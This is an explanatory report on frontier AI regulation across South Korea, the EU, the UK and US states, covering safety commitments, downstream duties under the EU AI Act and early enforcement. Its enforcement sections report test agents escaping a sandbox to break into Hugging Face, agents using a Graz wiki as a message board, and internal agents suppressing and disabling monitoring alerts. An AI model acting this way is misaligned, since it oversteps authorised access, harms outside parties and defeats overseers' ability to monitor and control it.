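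The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. Chambers, a legal publisher, lists three grounds for a fine: not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying an order to correct a violation. A developer with no risk management programme would therefore be fined only if it disobeyed a ministry order to write one. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which gives a frontier developer more reason to worry than the fine does.

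The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so they could begin in January 2027 at the earliest. It is also postponing most investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this time, but it will have trouble finding violations it isn't investigating.

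Companies also complain that they don't know what to do. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported criticism in November that the act leaves it unclear who has which duties, and who is liable when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. This uncertainty is a decent reason to wait before fining a small company over a missing label, but a weaker reason to delay fines for frontier developers, who already write similar risk assessments for the EU and California.

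### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, but three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, never joined.

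Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says the framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. The company must also explain whether outsiders, such as governments and academics, help assess its models and check that it follows the framework.

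The companies' strongest promise is not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below their thresholds. SB 53 has no such rule. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, and can revise their approach later if they publish their reasons. They can also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

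The commitments have a deadline but no penalty for missing it. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed no framework for six signatories. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory that falls behind its rivals may have no models they cover.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks in which it and the participants worked out ten principles. It published them on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, along with academics, officials and charities.

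It's not clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse calls the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but the Ditchley Foundation describes them only as contributors in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Faisal reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) that the document has no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company "welcomes" the principles, which commits it to less than signing would.

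Most of the principles are hard to disagree with. AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared, and "prudence at the frontier is common sense". The explanations that accompany the principles are sometimes more specific. Faisal reports that only a human may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom. People should also be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about matters such as their health or education, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

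The principle about killing could be awkward for a company that supplies the Pentagon under an "any lawful use" clause, since the clause leaves that choice to the military. But the principles set no deadline, nobody monitors whether companies follow them, and breaking them has no stated consequence. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and journalists can still cite them against a company later. This would work better if the company had clearly signed. The Seoul commitments are more useful for this purpose because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

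An American pledge from September 2026 sets firmer deadlines. LaCasse reports that major developers and the White House's AI task force agreed to them under a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

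### Operating under all of these rules

CSIS compared the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and several American laws and proposals, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks, and reduce them. South Korea's rules for high-performance AI impose mostly the same duties, except that developers send their documents to the ministry and don't have to publish them. China's Interim Measures match these duties poorly, because the assessment they require is mainly about content and data.

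| | China | South Korea | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Any generative AI offered to the public | 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | Usually above 10^25 FLOP for the safety duties | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Approval before a public launch? | Yes, in practice | No | No | No |
| Who gets the safety documents? | The CAC | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The AI Office | The public, with redactions |
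| First report of a serious incident | No deadline in the Interim Measures | 24 hours | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours or 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |

Outside China, the rules differ mostly in timing and paperwork. A developer could review its risks every quarter for Korea, define measurable risk tiers for the EU, publish the framework for California and hire an auditor for Illinois without any of these steps conflicting. It could also report every serious incident within 24 hours, though it would need separate lists of what counts as a serious incident.

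China's content rules are harder to combine with the other rules, because they affect what the model tells its users. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem by not offering their services in mainland China. Alibaba can't do that, because it sells AI both in China and abroad. It could use the same tests for dangerous capabilities everywhere, but a model that passes the Chinese test on political questions may give foreign customers answers they consider censored. Alibaba therefore has a reason to run different versions.

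## Who is responsible when other companies build on a developer's model?

An employer that uses AI to sort job applications usually buys a recruitment tool from a software firm, which pays the developer for access to its model. The EU AI Act imposes duties on all three companies, while the American frontier laws impose them only on the developer.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain in the EU uses the tool to hire staff.

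| Company | Role under the AI Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk AI system | 2 December 2027 |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | 2 December 2027 |

### What the developer owes the software firm

The developer keeps its duties for the model when other companies build it into their products. It must also give the software firm a set of documents, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

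- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the developer distributes the model
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

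The list doesn't include test results or known weaknesses, although the documents are meant to help the firm understand what the model can and can't do. A firm that wants to know whether the model rates a CV differently when only the name changes will probably have to test this itself.

A firm that builds on a developer's model can also try to negotiate. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the firm and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to meet its own duties. A small firm has little bargaining power against a company worth a trillion dollars, so the developer's standard terms will usually determine how much help it gets. The AI Office may publish model contract terms for high-risk systems, but nobody has to use them.

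If the developer withholds the documents, the firm can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but the firm must give its name and explain the problem in detail. A firm whose only product runs on the developer's model may decide that complaining is too risky.

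### What the software firm and the employer owe

The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, but not every recruitment tool qualifies. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 counts a tool that filters and ranks candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision. A tool that only checks job adverts for discriminatory wording isn't high-risk.

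The software firm has the longest list of duties. Before it sells the tool, it must:

- find and reduce the risks, such as a tendency to rank older applicants lower
- check the data it uses for training and testing for errors and bias
- write technical documentation, and instructions for employers
- make the tool keep logs, and design it so that a person can understand and overrule a ranking
- make sure that the tool is accurate, robust and secure
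- register the tool in an EU database

For recruitment tools, the firm certifies its own compliance without needing an outside inspector's approval. After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents.

The supermarket chain's duties are lighter. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell its workers and their representatives before it starts using the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it has reason to believe that the tool is dangerous even when used correctly, it must stop using it and warn the firm and the authorities. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that a rejected applicant can ask the chain for a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements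 of the decision.

Some employers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the tool. The assessment describes how and how often the employer will use the tool, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the employer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The employer sends the results to the authorities. But the European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket chain doesn't have to do an assessment, while a private hospital that hires nurses with the same tool probably does. This difference is hard to justify from the applicants' side, because a biased ranking harms a cashier as much as a nurse.

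The European Commission published a draft form for fundamental rights impact assessments in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

The December 2027 date also has an exception. Mayer Brown notes that the high-risk rules cover systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly. A software firm that launches its tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules for as long as it makes no significant change to the design.

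An employer can also take on the software firm's duties by accident. Suppose the supermarket chain has a general chatbot rank the CVs instead of buying a recruitment tool. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The chain would then need its own technical documentation, tests and registration. The same happens to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk tool or puts its own name on one, though companies can divide the duties differently by contract if the tool is rebranded.

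### The American laws stop at the developer

None of this applies under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The example model is below their threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and even if it were trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, only its developer would have duties. The vetoed SB 1047 went further and, as CSIS notes, also put duties on auditors.

The narrow scope makes some sense, since these laws are about catastrophes and a biased recruitment tool isn't one. Rejected applicants can still rely on ordinary discrimination law. The gap matters more when a company connects a frontier model to a laboratory or a power grid. The frontier laws require the developer to describe its precautions, but they don't require the company that made the dangerous connection to describe any.

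### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

The software firm may want to train the model further on old job applications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't settle who must comply with the rules for general-purpose models after such a change. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm must comply if its further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

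For the example model, the line is:

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP is ten thousand times smaller than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it would train this model on about 670 million tokens, or 670,000 CVs of a thousand tokens each. To reach the threshold, the firm would need about 6.7 trillion tokens, or 6.7 billion CVs, which is more than exist.

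A firm often won't know how much compute the developer used. According to Freshfields, if the firm can't estimate the figure either, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The figure for a model with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is still more than three thousand times the compute used in the firm's run.

According to the European Commission, a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. The rule therefore protects small firms well, but it does much less to identify dangerous changes, because compute is a poor measure of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a small set of examples and a tiny fraction of the original compute. The rule wouldn't make that person the provider of the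 altered model, though the result could be far more dangerous than a version trained on a trillion extra tokens of Finnish. The Commission calls the one-third threshold indicative, and the threshold is meant to detect a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore depart from it in a bad enough case, but the company would have had no warning.

A company can also become responsible for somebody else's model by bringing it into the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, it has no EU duties for a product that another company sells there (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this exception). The company that brought the model into the EU takes on those duties instead, even if it hasn't changed a single parameter, and would have to document a training process it never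 saw.

### How developers regulate their customers

A developer's contracts apply much more widely than the modification rule. For instance, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review. A software firm that builds a tool for employers on an OpenAI model has to design it accordingly, and will normally put the same condition in its contracts with them. An employer such as a supermarket chain must then follow OpenAI's rule, even though it has never signed anything with OpenAI.

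The contracts also divide the cost of lawsuits through indemnities, which are promises to pay for legal claims against another party. Developers commonly promise to cover business customers against copyright claims over the model's output. In return, the customer covers claims that arise from its own product or from breaking the usage policy. If rejected applicants sued the developer, the software firm might have to pay. This protection is valuable because developers already face lawsuits over harm to users, but an indemnity from a firm with ten employees and no insurance isn't worth much. An indemnity also can't transfer a legal duty. If the software firm skips its risk assessment, the authorities can fine it even if the contract makes someone else pay.

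Developers enforce their policies with software that scans customers' requests for signs of misuse, and they can suspend an account. For a firm with one product, a suspension can be worse than a fine. Developers can also cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. News reports said that OpenAI was about to acquire Windsurf. Anthropic was entitled to choose its customers, and Windsurf could still get Claude through other suppliers. But a public regulator would lose in court if it withdrew a company's licence because a rival was buying the company.

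It's fair to call developers regulators of their own customers, because they write general rules, watch for violations and impose penalties. They don't have to consult anyone before changing a rule, and a customer can appeal to an independent body only by suing under the contract.

EU law pushes developers further into this role. The draft guidance summarised by Mayer Brown treats a general system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. Article 25 also exempts the original provider from helping a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, if the provider clearly specified that the system should not be changed in that way. A developer can therefore avoid two sets of obligations by banning recruitment in its chatbot's terms, even if it isn't worried about recruitment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the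 official text of the Digital Omnibus, lists usage restrictions and abuse detection, which the company itself enforces, among the safeguards that can keep an AI system from producing sexual images of people without their consent.

A software firm that dislikes one developer's rules can move to another developer, but it would have to test its tool again on the new model and might have to treat the switch as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

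### What changes when the weights are public

The software firm could avoid much of this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The developer then can't read the firm's requests or cut it off. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find out about a violation some other way and go to court.

The firm's own duties stay the same. The Act generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not high-risk ones, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026). So the recruitment tool needs the same tests and documentation whether the firm rents the model, downloads it, or gives the finished tool away.

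The firm may get less help, though, if the model is free, open-source and below the systemic-risk level, because the developer is then exempt from providing the documents in Annex XII. PPC Land reports that a developer loses this exemption if it charges for commercial use or if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is used only for security.

Article 25 requires a written agreement, and it exempts suppliers of open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, this means that a developer that publishes its weights needs an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on them, including companies it has never heard of. A standard document that accompanies the licence might be enough, but a developer can hardly offer technical help to companies it doesn't know.

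Open weights therefore give the software firm more freedom without reducing its legal responsibility. This arrangement is reasonable for a competent firm but risky for one that relies on the developer to catch its mistakes.

### Does knowing the model best earn the final say?

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that developers shouldn't have the last word on how companies use their models. Developers often know a model's abilities and failures best, and Wang thinks this justifies control over whether to release the model and which dangerous tools it can use, but not over a particular action inside another organisation.

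The argument depends mainly on who knows the relevant facts and who is accountable for the result. Wang gives the example of an AI agent sending a file to an outside law firm. The developer can see the transfer, but it can't tell whether the firm is an approved partner, whether the account belongs to the company, or whether a manager approved the transfer. The company knows all this, and it will have to answer to a regulator or customer if the file goes to the wrong place. Wang says a developer with the final say would have "authority without consequence".

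Wang also compares official guidance in the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that none gives developers sole authority over use. The EU comes closest, but even there Article 26 lets employers organise human oversight in their own way. IBM found in a survey that two-thirds of technology executives were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, which Wang takes as a sign that authority and responsibility no longer rest with the same people.

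The argument works well for the supermarket chain. The developer should not decide whom the chain hires, because it doesn't know what the job involves, who else applied or what local labour law requires.

Wang's argument works less well when the harm falls on outsiders. Wang would give authority to whoever bears the consequences, assuming this is the organisation using the AI. But a job applicant rejected because of a biased ranking bears more of the consequences than the employer does, and has no authority whether the developer or the employer is in charge. The organisation's knowledge of local facts also doesn't prevent harm that it wants, as when a company uses a model to spy on its critics.

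Wang's scoring also favours the conclusion. Wang compares developers and users on six criteria, and users score better on five. Two of those five are whether the controls work across different vendors' software and whether they leave a complete record. Both are features of a good compliance product more than reasons to give someone authority, and Wang, who works at a company, developed such a system in earlier research. Wang acknowledges that this connection could bias the paper.

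### The case for keeping control with the developer

A developer can see patterns across all its customers. An attacker who splits a cyberattack across twenty accounts at different companies may look harmless to each of them, and only the developer could connect the requests. The developer can also fix a fault once for everybody, while a thousand software firms would fix it at different speeds or not at all. Wang accepts part of this argument and supports minimum safeguards set by developers.

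Developers make mistakes in this role too. A security firm testing a client's network with permission sends much the same requests as an attacker, so strict monitoring will block some honest customers. A bad rule also affects every customer at once. The Windsurf case shows how hard it can be to separate a developer's judgement about customers from its interest in beating competitors.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Wang leaves responsibility for dangerous capabilities with the developer, and hardly anyone wants developers to approve individual file transfers. The harder cases are general bans on lawful uses, such as Anthropic's refusal of two military uses. Knowing the local facts doesn't settle these cases, because the dispute is about a whole category of actions. A company should normally be free to decline such business. The objection to a ban gets stronger if the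 few companies at the frontier all adopt it, because customers then face something close to a law that no legislature passed.

For ordinary products, a sensible division of responsibility would let developers block severe misuse and set minimum safeguards, but require them to give notice and reasons before suspending a business customer, except in emergencies. Users would decide the rest within the law. This works only where relevant laws exist. In a country with no rules on AI in hiring, the developer's usage policy may be the only thing that requires a person to review an application before the employer rejects it, and an employer with the final say could drop that review to save money.

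## How have the new laws been enforced so far?

Most of these laws are too new to have produced many cases. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August. As of early December, no fine under either law appears to be public. But regulators have sent formal questions, and California has taken OpenAI to court under older laws.

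### What a violation can cost

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is:

0.03 × €30 billion = €900 million

The €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because above that level 3% of turnover is a larger sum. In theory, a start-up with €50 million in turnover could be fined 30% of its annual turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

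State fines are much smaller. California's attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 by a large developer. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with €30 billion in annual turnover takes in a million euros about every 18 minutes, so a single fine of this size would hardly deter it.

A state could seek a separate fine for each violation, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. Skipping a monthly test for a year could count as one violation or twelve. The publicity would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, especially a listed company such as Anthropic, whose shareholders could sue if it had misled them about safety.

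### From a question to a recall

The EU can also restrict a model or take it off the market. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers, which lead roughly through these steps:

1. The AI Office requests documents and information (Article 91).
2. It evaluates the model or has someone else do so, and can demand access to it (Article 92).
3. It usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
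4. The Commission orders the company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93).

A withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall also reaches customers who already have it. The difference is small for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off.

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model, or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. These violations may be the easiest to prove. To punish a false answer, the Commission mostly has to find out the truth, whereas punishing inadequate testing requires it to first establish what adequate testing would have been.

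### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. The group argued that a "high" rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

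OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

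Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project also disputed OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model had also already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. This objection holds even if OpenAI is right about the wording, since a company that can't measure an ability directly should be careful about ruling it out. But leading a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can work alone for days, so OpenAI's conclusion may still be correct.

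SB 53 gives courts little guidance on how to interpret an unclear framework. In contract disputes, judges often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but in cases about penalties they tend to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. If courts took the second approach, a developer with a vague framework would be safer than one with a precise one, which is the opposite of what legislators wanted.

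OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have followed, so developers still don't know how California interprets an ambiguous framework.

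### The break-ins of summer 2026

The next test of the laws was much more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models left their isolated test environment (the sandbox) and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had reasoned that it might have the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

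The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, then announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July. OpenAI said it hadn't known it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

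Anthropic then searched its own test records and found the three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures of this kind, though other developers may have had them too. Regulators can ask only about incidents they have heard of, so when disclosure is voluntary, their attention goes to the companies that disclose. A developer that watched OpenAI and Anthropic over the following months could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose.

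### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

California said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Going through the law's four kinds of critical safety incident shows why:

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or takes a model's weights, and a person is killed or injured | No, nobody was hurt |
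| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No, the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test designed to bring this out, and the risk of catastrophe materially increases | Probably not, but this is open to argument |

The law's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED says that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If the agents hid their movements from OpenAI, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The state's conclusion was still a reasonable reading of a narrow law, because the state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

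Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. Pho reports that by September he was arguing that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original version. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting on its own increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it did inform law enforcement and other authorities, and in August it asked California to extend the law to incidents during training and testing.

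A discovery from October comes closer to the fourth kind of incident. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, and the main question would be how much the risk had increased. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

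### The AI Office's requests

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes them from the point of view of a lawyer who represents model providers. He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. In the requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had already worked out which rules applied to them, written their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties.

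According to Cornelißen, more than 30 providers received a request. Most weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so this first round was partly a way to get them talking. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency.

The Commission's tone changed in September, after more details of the OpenAI incidents came out. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

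OpenAI had also filed an incident report with the Commission about agents that had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. The date matters because the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September. If they also waited weeks to tell the Commission, the report may have been late.

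Using someone's wiki without permission is much less harmful than breaking into Hugging Face, and SB 53 wouldn't have required a report of either. OpenAI may have filed in Europe only out of caution, but the Commission still received an account of an incident that California could not have demanded under SB 53.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't name the companies, but she said the requests covered topics including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape, how outsiders evaluate the models,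 and how developers monitor their use.

The Commission asked more questions in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Office was still asking how many incidents there had been. The companies may have answered slowly, or they may still have been finding new cases. As far as the public knows, the office was at the first of its four steps with OpenAI and Anthropic. In an open letter, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support all four steps, up to market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU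 to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

### Does the AI Act cover an escaped test?

Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the AI Office has no authority over these incidents because the AI Act exempts research and development. But that exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions".

The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which suggests a trial the company planned. OpenAI's test reached the real world by accident, so it probably doesn't fit the definition, and the lawyers have the better argument on this point.

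Their argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on this model and partly on a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and if it was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU at the time of the attack, it already had to manage that model's risks. OpenAI could reply that the version in the test had no safety filters and was therefore not the product it sold. A court might not accept this, because the Commission treats later work on a model as part of its lifecycle. The Commission would find it harder to make a case about the unreleased model, and would probably have to rely on OpenAI's plans to sell it later.

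The break-ins also happened before the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August, so a company could object that a fine for earlier conduct would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid both this objection and the dispute over testing by focusing on what the companies did afterwards. If OpenAI sold a model after 2 August without adequately reducing a risk that the July attack had exposed, or gave a misleading answer to a request, nobody would need to decide whether the July test was exempt.

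### California's lawsuit

California has taken OpenAI to court without relying on SB 53's reporting rules. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, but it doesn't cite SB 53.

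Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but wouldn't give details of all these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the claim that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

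OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other laboratories has some force, since Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems. But it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing, which is probably the central claim in the case. No court has ruled on it yet.

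The older laws offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties, make OpenAI change how it does business, and make it give up any profits from the practices. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. If a court counted a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge would probably award far less, but even a small fraction of that maximum would exceed a fine under SB 53.

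The nuisance claim is harder to make, because public nuisance traditionally covers things like pollution and blocked roads, and American courts disagree about whether it applies to dangerous products. California courts have been more open than most to applying it to products, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint. If Bonta won, a judge could tell OpenAI how to contain and monitor its tests, which SB 53 doesn't empower any official to do.

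### Florida and the lawsuits over harm to users

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, over its product rather than its tests. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced the case on 1 June. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

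Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the suicide of a 16-year-old and a mass shooting at Florida State University, both of which followed conversations with ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that Attorney General Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April over the shooting. Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

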